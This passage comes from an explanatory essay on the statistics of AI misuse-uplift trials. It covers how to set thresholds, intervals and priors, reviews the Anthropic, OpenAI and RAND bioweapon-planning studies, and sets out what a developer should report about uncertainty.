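Minimax regret lets the developer decide without choosing between the sceptical and optimistic priors. Regret is the cost of an action minus the cost of the best action under the same assumptions. With a cost ratio of 10, if the sceptical prior is right, adding safeguards costs 0.99 and leaving them out costs 0.10, so adding them has a regret of 0.89. If the optimistic prior is right, leaving them out costs 3.5 and adding them costs 0.65, so leaving them out has a regret of 2.85. The developer chooses the action with the smaller worst-case regret, which is adding safeguards.

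When the cut-off lies between the lowest and highest probabilities, safeguards are justified under this method if the midpoint of the two exceeds F / (F + M). Here the midpoint is 18%, so a miss has to be at least 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The method's weakness is that it uses only the two extremes, so the choice of priors still needs defending. Anyone who gets a prior with a 90% probability of doubling into the set raises the midpoint to 45%.

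Charles Manski, an economist who has applied minimax regret to medical treatment, uses a version with no prior. It judges a decision rule before the data arrive, by its worst expected regret over every possible true effect. For uplift, when M and F are fixed, the worst cases lie at the threshold. Expected regret is M times the chance of leaving safeguards out if the true uplift is just above the threshold, and F times the chance of adding them if it is just below. The worst expected regret is lowest when these two are equal, which happens if the developer adds safeguards whenever an upper confidence bound with coverage M / (F + M) exceeds the threshold.

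With a cost ratio of 10, that is the 91% upper bound again. For the trial's core tasks alone, the textbook formula puts this bound at 1.88, so the rule would not call for safeguards, but the version with two priors would. The difference comes entirely from the optimistic prior, which gives weight to the forecast that AI would help. Rejecting priors also means ignoring such forecasts and anything learned from other tasks.

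### Anthropic's uplift trials

AI developers have published few human trials of misuse uplift. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

Anthropic described that trial in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Under the thresholds Anthropic had set, uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

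The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic reported ratios to the control group's score of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, without intervals, and compared them with the thresholds. The trial's description does not define the ± figures, and the range for each ratio depends heavily on what they mean. The table assumes that the logarithm of each ratio follows a bell curve, a rough approximation for groups this small.

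| If the ± figure is | Opus 4, 95% range | Probability above 2.8 | Sonnet 4, 95% range | Probability above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard error | 0.85 to 7.6 | 43% | 0.54 to 5.3 | 20% |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 0.95 to 3.0 | 5% |
| The spread of individual scores (nine people) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 1.2 to 2.5 | Under 1% |

Opus 4's estimate of 2.53 was below the rule-out threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" and released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required at that level. Every row of the table supports that decision if a miss is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. In its published account, Anthropic based the decision on a judgement that the two numbers were close, not on a numerical upper bound.

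The case of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic concluded did not meet the ASL-3 bar, is less clear. The trial alone supports that conclusion under the last row, but under the first row it leaves a one-in-five chance that uplift was above 2.8. Anthropic had other evidence, including red-teaming and benchmarks, so the decision may well have been right, but a reader can't tell how much the trial contributed to it.

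The trial could have ruled uplift out or left the question open, but it could not have shown that a model had crossed the upper threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, short of the required ratio of 5. The company gave a rise of 0.8 in "raw uplift" as an alternative, but if that means the difference in scores, the largest possible rise was 0.75.

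### Thresholds for expert users

Later trials tested whether models help specialists, the concern behind Anthropic's next level, ASL-4. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise were asked to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: a mean score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the group using the model. Registering them in advance was good practice, but both apply to averages, so a group's average could stay on the safe side of a threshold while its interval crossed it.

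The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures, compared with 8.36 for an earlier group with Opus 4. However, the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task instead of two, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic warned that its thresholds were very conservative and might change, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered its rule-out threshold to 1.8 critical failures, and the group with the model averaged 6.6. A group averaging 4 failures would have triggered a warning under the old threshold but not under the new one. The lower threshold may be scientifically justified, since a protocol with four fatal errors won't work. But changing a threshold after seeing results near it makes outsiders suspicious, and the usual remedy is to report the result against both thresholds.

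The Opus 4.6 card also gives the Opus 4.5 group's average score as 0.61, while the earlier card gave 0.668. Sampling formulas do not include the uncertainty from this kind of change in a past trial's reported score, which here was almost 9%.

Anthropic estimated that Opus 4.6's uplift remained below the ASL-4 threshold, based on expert red-teaming and "quantitative risk modeling". That suggests someone calculated a number, and possibly a range, but the published conclusion gives neither. For a separate threshold, on automated AI research, the company was unusually plain that the verdict was undecided. It said it was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and took precautions.

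### From trials to comparisons

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced these levels for chemical and biological weapons with two thresholds. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 defines CB-1 as a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. It defines CB-2 as the ability to substitute for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

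Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having passed because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than models it had already treated that way. For CB-2, it ran automated tests on Opus 5 but no uplift trial, reasoning that the model did not go beyond the earlier Claude Mythos 5. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and that none crosses CB-2.

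Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls this method a relative capability assessment. A developer can accept a new model if it is less capable than one already judged safe, or if it is about as capable as one with adequate safeguards and will have the same safeguards. The logic is sound and the method saves a great deal of money, but later verdicts can't be more certain than the original one. If there is a 10% chance that the reference model has crossed a threshold, every model of similar ability has roughly the same chance, and the verdicts would all be wrong together.

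The ranking can also be wrong for particular skills. Anthropic judges Haiku 5.5 much less capable than Mythos 5.1 of developing new biological weapons, yet Haiku did better on part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

Much therefore depends on the verdicts for the most capable models. In *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. It objects that the verdict rests mostly on subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that no outside body had verified it.

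Unanimous agreement on such a small panel establishes little by itself. If nine randomly chosen experts all agree that a model falls short, the 95% upper bound on the share of experts who would disagree is 28%. For three experts, it is 63%. The experts' reasons may be much more persuasive than their number, but readers would need to see those reasons. In the 2026 documents, the evidence for a verdict is mostly given in words. For example, Anthropic describes the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons as "limited".

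### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has named capability levels, including "High". Clymer and colleagues quote an early 2025 statement that describes OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of the high-risk threshold. Later that year, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI has also used the phrase "cannot rule out" for models near a threshold.

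These reports leave the verdict undecided, and acting on one can be the right choice when missing a crossing would do serious harm. None of them includes a numerical upper bound on uplift. "Cannot rule out" is true whether the probability of a crossing is 3% or 60%, but a developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards should add them only at 60%. "On the cusp" is no more precise, because it could mean that a model is close to the threshold or that one will cross it soon.

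### Should the upper bound decide?

The argument for basing the decision on the upper bound is that if unprotected release can do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards, the developer should have to show that uplift is low, and a wide range does not show this. Clymer and colleagues use this approach in their safety case, where the developer turns its verbal risk levels into numbers, calculates a deliberately cautious bound on the risk forecast for the coming month, and must keep that bound below the threshold. Using the upper bound also gives developers a reason to run good studies, because if they used the best estimate, a trial of ten people could clear a model as easily as a trial of a thousand.

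Critics object that under this rule a weak study triggers safeguards and nothing ever removes them. A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose a trial has 77 people in each arm and the model has no effect, so each person has a 6% chance of succeeding with or without it. The 95% interval would end below 2 in only about 19% of such trials, so the model would keep its safeguards about four times out of five.

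Anthropic's record suggests that this can last a long time. It couldn't rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4 in May 2025, and in 2026 it still found the equivalent question difficult to settle. Once safeguards are in place, there is also little reason to look further. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that, with mitigations in place, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential".

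One reply is that any rule favors one side when a study is imprecise. Suppose safeguards were required only when the whole 95% interval lay above 2. If the true uplift were 3, a study with the same 77-person arms would produce such an interval only about 12% of the time, so a model well over the threshold would usually go unprotected. The choice between these two defaults should depend on how much harm each would do when it is wrong.

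The upper bound also doesn't have to come from a 95% interval. If clearing a dangerous model is 10 times as bad as failing to clear a harmless one, a 91% upper bound is enough, and it would clear the harmless model in about 40% of trials instead of 19%. Pooling tasks and using defensible prior information would help further. This only partly answers the objection, because most small trials of harmless models would still fail to clear them.

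The most useful reply is to make the safeguards provisional. Anthropic described its measures for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional", a phrase that Ho and Berg (2025) quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* A provisional decision needs a review date and a statement of what evidence would reverse it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests surveying decision-makers before a study starts and registering what they expect its results to imply. A developer could state in one line that it will remove the safeguards if the 91% upper bound from a trial of at least 250 people per arm is below 2.

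Whether to fund that trial then depends on the value of the information it would provide, which will sometimes be too low to justify it. If the filters already exist and rarely trouble legitimate users, a false alarm does little harm, and keeping them indefinitely is a reasonable choice. The objection is stronger for broader restrictions. Anthropic applies expanded biology safeguards to Opus 5.5 that also limit access to research capabilities with beneficial uses, but it released Sonnet 5.5 without them. With such restrictions, a false alarm also harms scientists, and a developer that considers only its own losses will do too little to find out whether the restrictions are necessary.

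## Writing the report and checking a published one

A developer that adds or drops safeguards after an uplift trial has to justify the decision to people who never saw the data. One paragraph with the right numbers could let them check the conclusion, which they can't do from a verdict such as "cannot rule out" alone.

### What to report, in order

An adequate statement about uplift has eight parts:

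1. The estimand, which includes the people, the task, the model and its safeguards, the comparison, the outcome, and how the analysis treats people who quit.
2. The number of people and the number of successes in each arm.
3. The estimate, its interval and the method that produced the interval.
4. The nominal coverage, and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.
5. Any prior, with the results under other reasonable priors.
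6. The probability that uplift exceeds each threshold that matters to the decision.
7. Uncertainty from outside the trial, separate from the trial's own range and with its source.
8. What the team registered in advance and what it changed afterwards.

The raw counts matter most. A reader can use them to recalculate the ratio, the difference and the interval by any method, so other omissions matter less.

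Here is how the statement might read for an invented trial:

> The team estimated how much access to Model M, with its safeguards off, changed the share of novices who completed a laboratory task within four weeks, compared with internet access alone. It randomly assigned 250 adults without laboratory training to each arm and counted anyone who quit as a failure. Thirty people succeeded with the model (12%) and 20 without it (8%). The difference is 4.0 percentage points (two-sided 95% confidence interval −1.3 to 9.4, Newcombe method) and the risk ratio is 1.50 (0.88 to 2.56, Koopman method). With a weak prior centred on no effect (95% range for the ratio 0.14 to 7.1), the median ratio is 1.46 (equal-tailed 95% credible interval 0.87 to 2.45), and the probability that it exceeds the threshold of 2 is 12%. That probability is 2% under a sceptical prior (0.5 to 2) and 27% under an optimistic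 one (1.1 to 4.5). These figures describe Model M only. Five outside experts judged that its successor would multiply the ratio by 1.2 (95% range 0.8 to 1.8), which gives the successor a median ratio of 1.75 (0.91 to 3.4) and a 35% probability of exceeding 2. The team registered the outcome, methods and priors before recruiting. It later extended the deadline by three days because of a power cut, before anyone had seen results by arm.

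A reader who distrusts the five experts can use the 12% figure alone, and a regulator with a different threshold can work from the credible interval, both without asking the developer for anything.

### What the existing standards require

No existing standard covers all eight parts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes closest, with 33 guidelines for trials with human participants. They recommend effect sizes in their original units with 95% confidence intervals, exact P values, one primary outcome named in advance, and checks on whether other reasonable analyses change the result. They also include a template sentence for claims, and a claim that doesn't fit it is probably overstated. The template has slots for the population, the AI condition, the effect and its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period.

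The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05, and recommend labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" over "significant". A strict level protects a young field from false discoveries, but in a misuse evaluation it also makes it easier to miss that a model is dangerous. At a 6% control rate, the stricter level raises the number of people needed for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from about 390 per arm to about 670. The guidelines' emphasis on estimation is much more useful here than the threshold, and they would be stronger for safety work if they also required an upper bound or a probability of exceeding a stated level. They state that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

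*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to benchmarks, although an appendix offers preliminary guidance on human trials. At minimum, a report must give either a standard error or a confidence interval and its level for each score. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs. *STREAM* goes further than the trial guidelines on interpretation by asking developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether evaluators disagreed.

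One of its sample texts reports a score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten runs of a whole benchmark. Another gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which over ten runs would produce almost the same interval. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. Using different questions might change the score by more than that.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also known as NIST AI 800-3. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models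 differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common standard error formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

The report favours generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the Active Site trial's model of people and tasks. These models narrowed the intervals further but required more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. The advice is mainly about analysis rather than what to report, and it concerns AI models working alone.

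The broadest advice comes from the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose members have published a series of posts on good practice. The post on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?* by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which is what the Wilson method gives.

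The post describes this interval as the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions. That range is a prediction interval, which would be about 1.4 times as wide. The mistake is small, but a reader who relied on this description would be too quick to conclude that a model had changed when its next score fell outside the interval.

| Standard | Applies to | What it asks for on uncertainty | What it leaves out |
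|---|---|---|---|
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Trials with people | Effect size, 95% interval, exact P value, sensitivity checks | Priors, upper bounds, probability of exceeding a threshold |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Interval or standard error, number of runs | Which source of variation the range covers |
| Keller and colleagues | Benchmarks | A defined accuracy measure, a statistical model and its assumptions | Human participants, safety thresholds |
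| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | AI evaluations in general | An interval in almost every case, limitations, conflicts of interest | Coverage level, method |

### Common errors

The invented trial found a ratio of 1.50, with a P value of 0.14. A summary could truthfully say "no significant uplift", but "no uplift" would probably be false. Under the weak prior, there is a 92% probability that the model helps at least a little and a 12% probability that it more than doubles success.

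A team that wants to claim there is no important uplift needs an equivalence test. The team states in advance the largest uplift it would consider unimportant, then checks whether the data exclude anything larger. For misuse, only the upper side matters, so the one-sided 95% upper bound just has to fall below that limit. The bound in the invented trial is about 2.4. If the limit had been 1.25 and the model truly had no effect, the team would have needed about 4,000 people per arm for a 90% chance of getting a bound below the limit. The trial guidelines suggest equivalence testing as an option for studies that expect little or no effect.

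Readers can also misread the error bars on charts. Many bars extend one standard error on each side of the estimate, so they cover the true value only about 68% of the time, or about 63% for an average from five people. In the invented trial, such a bar would run from 1.14 to 1.97, which appears to rule out both "no effect" and a doubling, but the 95% interval, 0.88 to 2.56, includes both.

Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies usually plot standard errors and often fail to label them. Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range", and Anthropic has explained how it computed some bars without stating what they represent. He credits METR with clearly labelled 95% intervals. Anthropic also didn't define the ± figures in its 2025 weapons-planning trial, so readers could not tell what they represented.

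Readers compare estimates by checking whether their error bars overlap, which is unreliable whether the bars show standard errors or 95% confidence intervals. If the bars for two equally precise estimates just touch, the P value for the difference is about 0.16 with standard errors and about 0.006 with 95% intervals. An interval for the difference itself lets readers judge the difference directly.

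A team that tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the model has no effect on any of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each outcome is tested at the 0.5% level. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but an effect that a single test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is now detected only 50% of the time.

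The correction makes a dangerous model easier to miss when it is applied to tests. When it is applied to intervals, it widens them. With ten outcomes, each interval would need 99.5% coverage, and the invented trial's would widen to 0.69 to 3.2. The higher upper end makes it harder for the team to claim that uplift is low, so correcting the intervals is the cautious choice. A developer who corrects the P values but not the intervals therefore reports the more reassuring version of both.

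The simplest way to handle multiple comparisons is to name one primary outcome in advance and report it without a correction. The report can give the other outcomes with uncorrected intervals and state how many there were. A correction is appropriate for claims the team chose because they stood out, such as "the model helped most with the fourth task".

The last error is to quote only the convenient end of a range. Given a range of 0.88 to 2.56, a developer could report that the data are consistent with the model making people 12% less successful, and a campaigner could report an uplift of "up to 2.6 times". A subtler version is to present the estimate as a limit, as in "at most 1.5 times", when "at most" should refer to an upper bound.

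### OpenAI's 2024 trial and the disputed correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of information about biological threats. As far as OpenAI knew, it was the largest human study of the subject at the time. Fifty biology experts with PhDs and 50 students took part. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, which made four arms of 25 people. Everyone answered written questions on five stages of creating a threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

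Average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The gains are not directly comparable because the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students spent some of their time getting past refusals.

OpenAI tested each combination of stage, metric and group separately, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found nothing significant. With five stages, five metrics and two groups, there were up to 50 tests. If the correction counted all of them, each result had to be significant at the 0.1% level, and a gain had to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 0.7 for a single test at the 5% level. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant in a test of total accuracy alone, with no correction.

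Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, criticized that footnote. He argued that the correction is for researchers who test many things without a clear hypothesis and report whatever turns up. In his view, this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate, so one uncorrected test was the right analysis and OpenAI had under-reported the risk.

He was right about the main question, but the argument would never have started if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome in advance. OpenAI identifies none of the five metrics as primary in its account, so a sceptic can always suspect that somebody picked total accuracy because it gave a significant result. OpenAI partly agreed with its critics, noting in its discussion that significance tests guard mainly against false positives, while in risk evaluation a false negative may do far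 more harm.

An interval would have made the dispute much less important. OpenAI's text gives none, but a reader can roughly reconstruct one from the footnote. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain and to the one-sided tests in the appendix, the standard error was at most 0.52 points, and the 95% interval for the gain was no wider than −0.2 to 1.9. "Mild" may be a fair description of a 0.88-point gain on a ten-point scale, but "at most" is not justified if the data are consistent with a gain of nearly 2.

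Some of Marcus's own numbers have the same weakness. He noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 on one stage, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and said that on one interpretation, experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed. The 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.65 to 26. If GPT-4 had made no difference, there would still have been a 17% chance that at least four of the five high scorers were in the GPT-4 group.

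He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five stages, which he compared to tossing five coins and getting all tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin tosses are independent, whereas the same 50 experts attempted all five stages. If stronger experts happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 arm, they would tend to do better on every stage, so the probability of getting this result by chance is higher than 1 in 32.

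Of the eight parts, OpenAI's account handled the estimand, the group sizes and the limits of the study well. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects and that written answers do not show whether anyone could make a weapon. It chose a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern for an individual answer, but set no threshold for how large an increase in such answers, or in the average score, would matter. It called for more research on that question.

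### RAND's 2024 red-team study

In the same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a red-team study for RAND. Small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. There were 15 teams, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Eight judges, four biologists and four security specialists, used a Delphi process to agree on scores for each plan's biological plausibility and practicality. DailyAI reported that plans from teams with a model scored slightly lower and that no team produced a workable plan.

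The team is the unit of analysis because its members produced one plan together. If the teams were split as evenly as possible, seven against eight, the 95% interval for the difference in average score would still extend about 1.1 standard deviations each way. A difference near zero would therefore be compatible with either a large benefit or a large handicap from the models. The study is good evidence that those models did not turn those teams into competent attackers, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

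Walsh (2024), who reviewed both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both may have overstated their conclusions. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its study covered only planning. OpenAI attributed the difference between the two results partly to its larger sample, its scoring, and its use of individuals and shorter tasks. But the results may not conflict, since both were compatible with a moderate uplift.

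Practice has improved unevenly since then. The Active Site team registered a primary outcome, published counts for each arm, and gave intervals from more than one analysis. Amazon's 2026 evaluation set a minimum size for a material effect. But system cards still give verdicts without a probability or an upper bound, and they often give readers less information for checking those verdicts than OpenAI's 2024 study, which at least showed scores and group sizes.

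### Security without hiding the uncertainty

Some details of a misuse evaluation should stay private. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists sensitive test questions, ways to defeat safeguards, and test sets that could leak into a future model's training data. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them.

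Almost nothing in the eight-part statement falls into those categories. An attacker learns nothing useful from a count such as "30 of 250" or from the name of the method used to calculate an interval. OpenAI published average gains while keeping its full task list and scoring rubric private. It also used a different biological agent for each task so that no participant learned a complete process.

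However, secrecy can widen the range itself. OpenAI limited its trial to 100 people partly because every participant would learn something about biological threats. That choice is reasonable, but the report should then show the wide interval that results.

Results for individual steps need more care, because they could show attackers where a model helps most. A developer can publish the overall result and give the breakdown to an outside body. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends this for sensitive details generally, with a statement from the outside body in the published report. A statement that only confirms that documents exist does little to help readers judge the uncertainty. The outside body could also confirm, for example, that it recalculated the interval from the raw counts and got the same upper end.

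Letting the institute try other analyses would also help. The trial guidelines cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. A standard interval doesn't include this variation between analysts.

A large uplift figure could attract attackers, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to publish it. But if it publishes ranges only when they are reassuring, readers will learn to treat a missing range as bad news, and the published ranges will give a biased picture of the field. The developer can avoid this by deciding before the trial which numbers it will publish whatever the result, and which it will send only to an institute.

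### How readers respond to ranges

Experiments on charts suggest that how a range is drawn affects what people conclude from it. Arawjo describes 2014 work in which Correll and Gleicher found two problems with error bars on bar charts. People judged values inside the solid bar to be more likely than values outside it, and they treated values within the error bar as possible and values beyond it as ruled out. They drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, which show the 95% interval as a solid block and fade out beyond it.

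Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. For the invented trial, the solid block would run from 0.88 to 2.56, and the shading above it would fade to 20% opacity at 3.0 and 2% at 3.7. The threshold of 2 would lie inside the solid block, where the shading doesn't show how much probability lies above the threshold, so the chart would still need the 12% figure beside it.

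Those experiments tested how accurately people read a range, not whether they trust whoever published it. In Yaniv and Foster's research, most participants shown the United Nations question preferred the narrow range even though it missed the answer, which is some reason to worry about trust. A developer who publishes 0.88 to 2.56 may therefore look less competent than a rival who publishes "1.5 times".

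But participants in that study lost nothing by preferring the wrong range, and a developer's critics read more closely. Marcus based much of his case against OpenAI on OpenAI's own footnote. One angry critic is weak evidence about readers in general, but his criticism is a reason to put the uncertainty next to the headline result. Bloomberg's report on OpenAI's study repeated the words "at most". If OpenAI had written that experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and that the true gain could be nearly 2, a journalist would have had to deliberately omit the larger figure to write the same story.
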